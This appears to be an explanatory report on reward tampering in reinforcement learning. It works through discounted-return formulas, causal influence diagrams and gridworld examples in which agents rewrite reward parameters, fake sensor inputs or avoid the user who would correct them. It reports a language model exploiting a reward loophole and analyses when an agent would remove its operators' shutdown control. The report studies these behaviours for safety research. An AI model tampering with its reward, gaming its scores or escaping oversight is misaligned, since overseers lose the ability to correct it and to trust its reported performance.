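# When Discounted-Return Maximising Agents Choose Reward Tampering over the Task

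## Discounted return, value and reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns what to do from numerical scores called rewards. A designer chooses a task and writes a rule that scores progress on it, and a learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In most versions, an early reward adds more to the total than a later one of the same size, and this weighted total is called the discounted return. Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score. For an agent that maximises discounted return, tampering is the better option whenever it is expected to yield a larger return than doing the task.

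### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state, or sometimes to each state and action. At each time step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$, and the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The process is called Markov because what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

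Whoever builds the model decides how much of the world the state includes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest that the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but that the state may have to cover the entire universe for an agent at work in the wider world. Textbook treatments assume that the agent cannot alter the reward function at will. A state that covers everything includes the computer that runs the reward function and the people who maintain it, so the assumption then holds only if somebody enforces it.

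### Return and value

The discounted return from step t onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Chance usually plays some part in what happens, so an agent can only work with the expected return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows the policy from then on. If the agent chooses as well as possible at every later step, the action values satisfy

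$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

with s′ the state that follows and a′ the action taken there. The value of a state is then simply the highest Q among its actions.

Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hallway with three steps of work left. The kitchen is next door and gives reward quickly. The garage takes a step to reach, and most of its dirt is at the far end.

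| First action | Reward now | One step later | Two steps later | Q at γ = 0.9 | Q at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5.71 | 4.75 |
| Garage | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6.66 | 2.50 |

At γ = 0.9 the garage is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 6 = 6.66 and the kitchen 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 5.71. A value-based agent takes the action with the highest Q, so the robot goes to the garage. At γ = 0.5 it goes to the kitchen. The choice switches at γ = 0.8, where both actions are worth 5.44. Q is calculated from rewards, not from dirt, so if the garage's final reward of 6 came from a faulty sensor, Q at γ = 0.9 would still be 6.66 and the robot would still go to the garage.

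The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts; as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The agent then behaves as if it had roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps left, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. For a controller that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 gives 20 steps, or about two seconds.

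The usual word for this number is "horizon", which is slightly misleading because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight, and one a hundred steps away keeps less than 0.003%. A reward beyond the horizon can still determine the choice if it is large enough, and rewards from tampering can be very large. Some analyses don't use discounting. Everitt and colleagues, for example, add up the rewards of a fixed-length episode at full weight, which amounts to setting γ = 1.

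### Agents that predict reward and agents that need not

An action has a Q value whether or not the agent estimates it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sorts learning methods first by whether they use a model of the environment, and then sorts those without a model by whether they learn values or a policy.

A value-based agent estimates Q from experience and uses the estimates to choose actions. In Q-learning, the standard example, each step moves the estimate for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. This update does not depend on what caused the reward.

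Training a policy-gradient agent adjusts the parameters of its policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Many versions also learn a value estimate to stabilise training, but the trained policy can act without it.

A model-based agent learns to predict the states and rewards that follow from its actions, and compares plans before it acts. It could in principle choose to tamper without having tried it, if its model correctly predicts the reward from tampering. An agent that learns only from its own rewards would normally have to tamper by chance first, or do something similar enough for its estimates to generalise.

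### Observed and intended reward

"Reward" has so far meant the number that reaches the agent. That number is the observed reward. The intended reward is the number the designer would give if the task were judged correctly. Everitt and colleagues write the two as

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_*)$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function in force at step t, and $\Theta_*$ for the settings that would express what the designer wants. The subscript on $\Theta_t$ matters: the settings can change over time, because the designer updates them or because the agent does. In many real systems there is a further gap, since the reward function has no direct access to the state and works from a camera image or a position reading.

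An agent's V and Q are sums of observed reward. Designers use observed reward because usually nobody can compute the intended reward on the spot.

### Tampering, exploiting and wireheading

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the reward process itself, and divide it into types by the part of the process the agent affects.

Reward-function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward. In one hypothetical case, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own update, and replaces its reward function with one that always pays the maximum. Designers often train reward functions on human feedback, so improperly influencing that feedback also counts as tampering. An agent with a faulty reward function is also tampering if it avoids the person who would repair it, even though it has altered nothing.

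Reward-input tampering falsifies the inputs to the reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car earns reward for reaching its destination. It finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be there already, so it stops driving. The reward function works correctly but calculates the reward from a false position.

An agent can also collect undeserved reward when the reward function is intact and its inputs are accurate. In a boat-racing game, the agent circled one spot to pick up bonus points and never followed the course. The program counted the points correctly, but the designer had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

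Reward hacking is the broad name that covers all of these. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

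so that a switch from π to π′ looks like an improvement by one measure and is a loss by the other. Their example is a householder who wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned, cares equally about all three, and rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 in observed reward, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. In intended reward the scores are 1 and 2. Had the householder rewarded the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal would be possible among the robot's choices of rooms.

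That second case is a fortunate exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies alike. The result has limited practical use, as they acknowledge, because it shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never come near either of them.

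The line between tampering and exploiting is not sharp. Whether an agent has tampered depends on what the designer meant to hold fixed, which Everitt and colleagues note is not specified in a plain MDP. For example, a robot may acceptably change the input to its reward function by turning its camera, but holding a picture in front of the lens is tampering. Skalse and colleagues go further and call the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could forbid every form of tampering if the state recorded the effects. On that view, the self-driving car has a badly written reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and also acknowledges that it is fuzzy.

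The distinction still matters because the problems need different repairs. Moving the points to the finishing line would fix the boat race, but no rule based only on the car's current GPS position can distinguish a true arrival from a false one. A better reward function offers no protection once the agent has replaced it, because its penalties no longer apply.

"Wireheading" is an older word for tampering that is still in use. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses both "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for direct manipulation of the reward channel. It reserves "reward hacking" for misspecified objectives, a narrower use of the term than this report's. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) apply "wireheading" to any corruption of the agent's internal parts that yields maximal reward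 without achieving the designer's goal. Their example is a cleaning agent that finds the memory address where its reward is stored and writes the highest value there.

The word goes back to experiments on rats that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The discovery was partly an accident. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, they were aiming for the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and put the first electrode well forward of it. He let the rat loose on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did so while the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to return there, and when he changed the place, the rat's preference changed too. The published results came from later animals, which pressed a bar to get the current. Everitt and colleagues recount that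 rats in such experiments kept pressing to the point of neglecting food and sleep. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven later supplied the word, for characters with a wire in the brain's pleasure centre.

The rat is a suggestive but incomplete model of an artificial agent. The current replaced the signal that food would normally cause, just as tampering replaces the signal that the task would normally cause. But the experimenters built the means of stimulation and switched it on for the first rat before it had done anything to earn it, whereas an artificial agent would usually have to find its own way to tamper.

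### The question in exact form

Take an agent in state s with two courses open to it. One begins with the action $a_{\text{task}}$ and carries out the task. The other begins with $a_{\text{tamper}}$ and interferes with the reward process. Tampering has the higher value if

$$Q^*(s, a_{\text{tamper}}) > Q^*(s, a_{\text{task}})$$

with both sides counted in observed reward, as the agent would receive it after any changes it had made. Intended reward appears on neither side, so the harm done by leaving the task undone has no weight in the comparison unless the observed reward happens to reflect it.

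Whether the inequality holds depends on the environment, the reward process and γ. The agent also needs a route by which to tamper. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, its rewards and the causal links between them, help to find such routes. Whether the agent acts on the inequality depends on how it chooses actions and what it has learned. A value-based agent with accurate estimates will tamper when the inequality holds, but one that has never encountered the tampering route may have a poor estimate of its value, or none. A policy-gradient agent may not compare values at all when it acts, and some researchers argue that training on reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward.

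## Finding the ways an agent could change its own reward

The first step in judging an agent is to list every causal path from its actions to the reward it receives. Some of these paths go through doing the task, and the rest are possible routes for tampering.

Standard MDPs leave these routes out, so *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulator without a protected reward channel. The simulator stores the current reward as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push like any other object. Moving the "offset" block makes the reading wrong until the simulator next writes a reward, while moving the "base" block makes every later reading wrong, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. The route exists without anyone adding a loophole, because the reward is stored in something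 the agent can reach, as it also would be in a computer's memory or a person's opinion.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows such routes as a graph. It has three kinds of node:

- A square is a decision node, something the agent chooses.
- A diamond is a utility node, a number the agent maximises. If there are several, the agent maximises their expected sum.
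- A circle is a chance node, which covers everything else.

A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the first node may causally influence the second. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the first node when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

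In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who must decide whether to water his lawn. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has come. In the diagram, the sprinkler is his decision and the greenness of the grass is his utility. Solid arrows run from the sprinkler to the grass, and from the weather to both the grass and the forecast. Dotted arrows run from the forecast and the newspaper to the sprinkler.

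The graph shows only which nodes may depend on which others. Calculating anything also requires the probabilities for each circle and diamond given the nodes that point to it, such as how green the grass gets after rain. It also requires a policy, which Mr Jones chooses and which can use only information from nodes with dotted arrows to his decision.

An ordinary MDP with three states looks like this. Each state $S_t$ has an arrow to its reward $R_t$. Each state and action together have arrows to the next state, and a dotted arrow from $S_t$ to $A_t$ shows that the agent sees the state before it acts. The first action can then reach later rewards in two ways:

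$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Both run through the state of the world, which is where the designer wants the agent to earn its reward.

### When an agent has an instrumental goal

An instrumental goal is an event that an agent brings about as a means to reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must in turn increase the observed reward.

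Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, but no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather, so the first condition fails. The second condition fails for side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, but Bob's payout doesn't depend on the car. Similarly, a robot that knocks over a camera while crossing a room has no instrumental goal to do so unless the camera affects its reward.

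On the graph, the two conditions become one test. A variable X can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path that follows the arrows from a decision to a utility node. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proved that this test is sound and complete for graphs with a single decision. This means that the incentive cannot exist without such a path, whatever the probabilities, and that if there is such a path, some choice of probabilities would create the incentive.

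Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test by imagining the agent's decision split into two copies, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the other effects. X passes if the first copy can still change the agent's utility. For a cleaning robot and its camera, the test is whether the robot could change its score if it could only alter the camera.

Some paths from X to the reward run only through the agent's own later decisions. Such a path gives the agent a reason to influence X only to make it more informative. For example, Mr Jones might want a more accurate forecast, and a robot might wipe a dirty lens so it can see. These paths still belong on the list, but they give the agent no reason to falsify anything.

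### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors demonstrate reward-function tampering in a gridworld, a small game on a board of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

The observed reward depends on two parameters that are themselves part of the board:

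$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter has its own tile, and when the agent stands on it, the parameter switches between −1 and +1. A third tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

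Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. The table shows the highest reward per step the agent can get under each setting once the objects are in place.

| Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | How the agent gets this setting | Best contents of goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Leaves everything alone | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
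| +1 | −1 | Visits the user | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | Steps once on the diamond tile | All three | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Steps once on the rock tile | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An optimal standard agent, meaning one that maximises the sum of observed rewards, sets both parameters to +1 and then gathers both rocks and diamonds. The number of objects in the goal area is never negative, so raising a parameter from −1 to +1 can't lower the reward and raises it whenever an object of that kind is there. The only drawback is the time the detour takes, which matters when comparing returns but seldom in a long episode.

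The table also shows that an agent might avoid the user even if it never touched a parameter tile, because the correction cuts its best observed reward from 2 to 1. Avoiding the user and stepping on a tile both work through the same variable, though they look like very different behaviour.

In the causal influence diagram, the reward function's settings $\Theta_t$ now have a node at every step, with arrows to that step's reward and to the next step's settings. The agent's action also has an arrow to the next settings. This adds new paths:

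$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$$

The old paths through $S_2$ remain. The user benefits from what happens to the diamonds, and rarely from the settings, so the reward the agent can get through the new paths may be worth nothing to the user. Everitt and colleagues conclude, as their Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They note one exception, which is that the agent gains nothing by tampering if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

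The faulty starting parameters aren't essential, because an agent can gain reward by tampering even when the designer gets the reward function right at the outset. The code in DeepMind's *AI safety gridworlds* contains a version with no user tile, in which both parameters start out correct. Its main board has three rocks and one diamond. Without tampering, the reward function gives at most 1 per step. If the agent steps once onto the rock switch, a goal area holding all four objects would give 4 per step, while the intended reward would be −2.

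A learning agent can find this route in practice. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, ran an earlier version of the game in which the agent can push a word that determines which objects give reward. There were more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. It seemed to do better than an agent redesigned to avoid tampering when measured by observed reward, but it did much worse when measured by diamonds. The board is tiny, so an agent that tries moves at random will probably bump into the word before long. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easily an agent would find a route that takes a long and exact series of steps.

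### Fake diamonds

In the second version of the game, the reward function stays intact and the agent falsifies the input to it. The agent and the reward function both receive only the same view of four squares above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area.

Two tiles now alter the agent's view. On each visit, one adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible squares, and the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to small pictures taped to a camera lens, because they stay in view wherever the agent goes. A fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most observed reward by visiting the diamond tile four times and then walking to the goal area, where the reward function counts four diamonds. The board in their drawing has only one real diamond, which the agent doesn't need to move.

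With $O_t$ for the view at step t and $\Theta^O_t$ for whatever governs how the view relates to the board, the new path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

This is the basis of the paper's Claim 6, that a standard agent may, but need not, have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

Sharing a view with the reward function slightly discourages the agent from tampering, because covering the lens also removes information the agent may need to earn later rewards. The diagram shows this as a path from the view through the agent's next action to a later reward. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can falsify that camera's picture and still see where it is going. A designer who adds a second camera to make the reward more reliable could therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper with it.

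### What a path can and cannot settle

If the diagram has no path from the agent's decisions through a variable to the agent's reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that variable. This conclusion holds however capable the agent is, but it depends on the diagram being accurate. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A diagram drawn from the game's rules would omit the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score. Ward and colleagues point out that a diagram can represent either the world as it is or the world as the agent believes it to be. For tampering, it is safer to draw the world as it is, because an agent that doesn't know of a route today may learn of it later.

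An agent can also behave as if a path existed when a correctly drawn diagram doesn't contain it. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the path from its action to that score doesn't pass through the state of the world. Yet the actor behaves as though it were steering the world towards reward, because training makes the critic's scores track the reward that actions produce. Everitt and colleagues suggest relying on the single-decision test only when no other part of the system adapts to the change being considered.

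Other paths are hard to remove. People have to observe an agent's behaviour to rate it, so there is always a path from the behaviour through the person to the rating. One proposal gives the person a second AI system as an adviser, which might point out errors or warn of manipulation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues show in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the original path remains and that the adviser creates a new one. The advice may make manipulation harder, but the graph can't show by how much.

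Every path in the graph has the same weakness. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but with the actual probabilities it may not. Because the graph shows whether a path exists but not how much it changes the reward, it also can't rule out that the agent's influence only ever lowers the reward, or raises it by less than doing the task would.

Even the amounts of reward may not determine which policy an agent chooses. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user will watch anything that matches their taste, as well as addictive content. One optimal policy serves the user's taste and the other always shows the addictive content. Both policies earn the same reward, and the arrows are the same for each.

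Tests on language models provide a less clear example. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models on text versions of older gridworlds without telling them the objective or how the reward worked. One game, Tomato Watering, has a square that makes dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on a hidden score for the real task, which is consistent with it using that square. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, leaving observed reward uncollected even though the same square was available to it.

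### Stating what counts as tampering

Even with a complete list of paths, the designer still has to determine which ones are tampering. Everitt and colleagues require the designer to state the conditions under which the reward function should come to match the intended one. Formally, these are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. In the first rocks-and-diamonds game, the agent must not walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking such a condition.

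Without these conditions, the game is an ordinary MDP. The parameter tiles are just squares that change the payoffs, and a good player steps on them.

A second, hidden score only partly helps to identify reward tampering. DeepMind's code keeps one that adds 1 for each diamond in the goal area and subtracts 1 for each rock, regardless of how the switches are set. A large gap between the observed and hidden rewards is a sign of reward hacking, but the boat that circled for bonus points would show the same gap without tampering with anything.

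For input tampering, the designer has to state how far the relationship between the facts that matter and the reward function's input may vary. A limit based on the full state would miss some tampering. For example, a camera with a picture taped to its lens still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state hasn't changed, but the relationship between the diamonds on the board and the diamonds in the image has.

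These conditions take a sentence or two to write for a board of squares, but they are much harder to write for the personal assistant that Kumar and colleagues describe, which learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. But recommending a game is normal for an assistant, and almost any useful advice changes what a person wants next. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, so somebody still has to decide which influences count as manipulation.

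## Comparing the discounted returns of tampering and of the task

Once an agent has a way to tamper, its choice between tampering and the task depends on how much reward each gives and when. The calculation is easiest when the agent knows both exactly. Suppose the task gives reward r at every step, while tampering takes d steps of preparation with no reward and then gives M at every step. Suppose also, for now, that nobody interferes and the process never ends.

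### The longest worthwhile delay

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The task is therefore worth r/(1 − γ). Tampering yields the same kind of stream, except that it pays M and starts d steps later, so discounting multiplies the whole stream by $\gamma^d$. Tampering has the higher value if

$$\frac{\gamma^d M}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r}{1-\gamma} \qquad\text{or, more simply,}\qquad \gamma^d > \frac{r}{M}$$

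Solving for d gives the delays at which tampering still wins:

$$d < \frac{\ln(M/r)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

The table shows the longest such delay in whole steps, with M set to 1.

| Task reward r | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 223 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |

The delay grows about tenfold with each column to the right. The size of the tampering reward has a weaker effect because the delay grows with its logarithm. Raising M from 10 times r to 100 times r only doubles the delay.

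With no delay, tampering yields a higher return than the task at every γ above zero, as long as M exceeds r. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves this for an agent with an action that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the task can give. The agent takes that action as soon as it can, whatever it believes about the parts of the world it can't see. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) has a similar lemma for models that grade their own work. Nayebi's proof counts the new reward from the step on which the agent acts. If the change takes effect one step later and the action itself earns no reward, then d is 1, and an agent with γ below r/M keeps to the task. Under Nayebi's assumption r/M is less than one half, so this exempts only agents that value a reward one step away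 at less than half its immediate value.

Gaining lasting control of a reward may take far more than one step. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that it could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. If tampering takes 1,000 steps without reward, M would have to be about 23,000 times r for an agent with γ = 0.99 to prefer tampering to the task. At γ = 0.999, M would only have to be about 2.7 times r.

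The time that 1,000 steps take depends on the system. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that takes a step every hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. If 1 − γ is the chance that the process ends at each step, γ is about 0.999998. With r = 0.8 and M = 1, an agent with this γ would gain by spending twelve years preparing to tamper, even if it received no reward during that time.

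Preparation may also pay something, since an agent can often keep up part of its work in the meantime. If each preparatory step pays c, with c less than r, the condition becomes

$$\gamma^d > \frac{r-c}{M-c}$$

With r = 0.8, M = 1 and c = 0.6, the longest worthwhile delay at γ = 0.99 rises from 22 steps to 68. If the agent can prepare without losing any reward, so that c equals r, tampering is worthwhile however long the delay.

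All this assumes that the agent looks far enough ahead to see the tampering reward. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) places a planning agent in a maze with a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 about three times in four. One other tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$. At the agent's γ of 0.99, a reward that large would justify a detour of more than 3,000 steps. But the agent planned only six steps ahead, so it searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile came within six steps, and then went straight to the tile. Tampering had offered the higher discounted return all along, but the short planning horizon had hidden it. The demonstration was designed to illustrate wireheading, so it is poor evidence of how often agents come across such tiles.

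### When the episode ends

An agent with only N steps left has less time to make up for unpaid preparation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) handles a fixed end by letting the discount function drop to zero after the last step. Both reward streams then stop at the same point, and tampering wins if

$$\gamma^d > \frac{r}{M} + \gamma^N\left(1 - \frac{r}{M}\right)$$

The extra term on the right makes the condition harder to meet. With r = 0.8 and M = 1, the longest worthwhile delays are:

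| Steps left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 22 | 135 |
| No end | 2 | 22 | 223 |

The end of the episode matters only to patient agents, meaning those with γ close to 1. For a fully patient agent (γ = 1), the condition is d < N(1 − r/M), so here d must be less than a fifth of the remaining steps. No agent gains from 20 steps of preparation with 100 steps left, or from even one unrewarded step with five left.

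This limit holds only if the agent's return stops at the end of the episode. If the altered reward function carries over to later episodes and the agent's return includes their rewards, N must also include the steps in those episodes.

Some agents maximise long-run average reward, with no discount factor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as an alternative objective for a process that never ends. A finite delay doesn't affect a long-run average, so tampering gives the higher average whenever M exceeds r, however long the preparation takes. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the advantages of this objective where the environment gives no natural value for γ. For slow tampering, though, adopting it has the same effect as setting γ arbitrarily close to 1.

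### The chance of being stopped

Now suppose the agent can tamper immediately in a process that never ends, but that before each later step there is a chance p that somebody stops it for good. From then on it earns nothing. The chance of still being in operation shrinks by a factor of 1 − p at each step, just as the discount shrinks by γ, so tampering is worth M/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Comparing this with r/(1 − γ) shows that tampering wins only if

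$$p < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{M}{r}-1\right)$$

With r = 0.8 and M = 1, the limit on p is about 2.8% per step at γ = 0.9, 0.25% at γ = 0.99 and 0.025% at γ = 0.999. A higher γ therefore favours the task here. An agent that is stopped also loses the reward it would have received from the task, which is worth 8 at γ = 0.9 and 80 at γ = 0.99.

Ten steps of preparation without reward would lower the limit at γ = 0.99 from 0.25% to 0.13%, even if the risk begins only once the tampering yields reward. If M exceeds r/(1 − γ), there is no limit, because a single step of tampering yields more than the discounted return from doing the task forever. The agent then tampers even if somebody is certain to stop it straight afterwards. This requires M to be more than 10 times r at γ = 0.9, and more than 100 times r at γ = 0.99.

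The result also depends on what happens to the agent afterwards. Suppose that the people who catch it restore the reward process and put the agent back to work. It then earns M until they catch it and r from then on, so its gain over doing the task throughout is

$$\frac{M-r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

This is positive for every p. Even if detection after one step is certain, the agent gets M − r more from tampering than from the task, or 0.2 in the example. Monitoring that only ends the tampering therefore does not deter the agent, however likely detection is.

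One step of preparation without reward changes this, because the agent then needs several steps of tampering to recover the reward it gave up. In the example, it would tamper only if p were below 14% at γ = 0.9, or below 24% at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent is now more willing to take the risk, because its job is no longer at stake.

A penalty has a similar effect. If the agent loses F when caught and then returns to the task, immediate tampering wins only if

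$$M - r > \gamma p F$$

At p = 1%, a penalty of about 22 is enough to deter an agent with γ = 0.9, and about 20 is enough at γ = 0.99. The same formula covers the two earlier cases, since stopping the agent for good is equivalent to a penalty of r/(1 − γ) and sending it back to work is equivalent to a penalty of zero. However, the penalty must lower the reward the agent observes, so whoever catches an agent that has replaced its reward function must undo the change before applying the penalty.

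Dewanto and Gallagher point out that γ accurately accounts for the risk of being stopped only if that risk doesn't depend on what the agent does, as with an engine failure. The risk of detection does depend on the agent's actions, so the calculation needs to include p separately.

If the agent faces the same risk whether it tampers or works, γ(1 − p) replaces γ on both sides. Immediate tampering then has the higher return whenever M exceeds r, and the risk affects the choice only if there is a delay. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 22 steps to 11.

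The risk can even fall on the task alone. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, analyses an agent whose operators may shut it down at any step with probability p. The agent can pay a one-off cost C and give up a step's reward to remove their control permanently. Its reward per step is the same either way, and with that reward set to 1, removing control has the higher value if

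$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a shutdown probability of p = 1% per step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove its operators' control. At γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up as much as 3.74 steps' worth. At γ = 0.5 and p = 50%, it would not remove their control even if it had to give up nothing. Removing the operators' control isn't always reward tampering, but a designer who relies on frequent shutdowns to deter tampering should consider this result, because shutdowns that also hit agents doing their work reduce the value of the task and increase the value of escaping oversight. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which favours confrontation.

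### How γ changes the choice

A high γ increases the value of tampering whose rewards are delayed but lasting, and reduces the value of tampering that brings a quick reward but lowers later ones. For example, a tampering route with 50 unrewarded steps, r = 0.8 and M = 1 gives a higher return than the task only if γ is above 0.9955. Now suppose that falsifying a sensor brings a single extra reward of 2 but damages the sensor, so that every later reward is 0.1 lower. The agent gains only if 2 exceeds 0.1γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below about 0.95.

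Tampering can also bring an early loss, then a gain, then a lasting loss. Suppose that, relative to the task, it loses 1 unit of reward now, gains 3 on the next step, and loses 0.2 on every step after that. Tampering then has the higher discounted return only when γ is between about 0.35 and 0.90. Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.8 to make the agent safer would therefore cause it to tamper.

In a process with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy can switch only a limited number of times as γ varies. Dewanto and Gallagher recount a 1966 result by Smallwood that the range of γ divides into a finite number of intervals, each with a single policy that is optimal throughout. Above some critical value, one policy stays optimal for every γ up to 1, a property known as Blackwell optimality. A designer can therefore work out whether the most patient agents would tamper without calculating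 every γ separately, although finding the critical value for a large system may be hard.

### A single prize, a perfect score, and doing both

Many tasks pay once, on completion. Suppose that the task pays a prize B after T steps and nothing else, while tampering pays m at every step from now on. Tampering wins if

$$m > (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T B$$

With a single prize of 100 that is ten steps away, tampering has the higher return if its reward per step, m, exceeds 3.5 at γ = 0.9, but m only has to exceed 0.9 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. A patient agent will therefore give up a large prize for a small reward that never stops. If instead a new task worth 100 begins each time the agent finishes one, m has to exceed about 9.5 at γ = 0.99, so the designer can remove most of the incentive to tamper by giving the agent more work.

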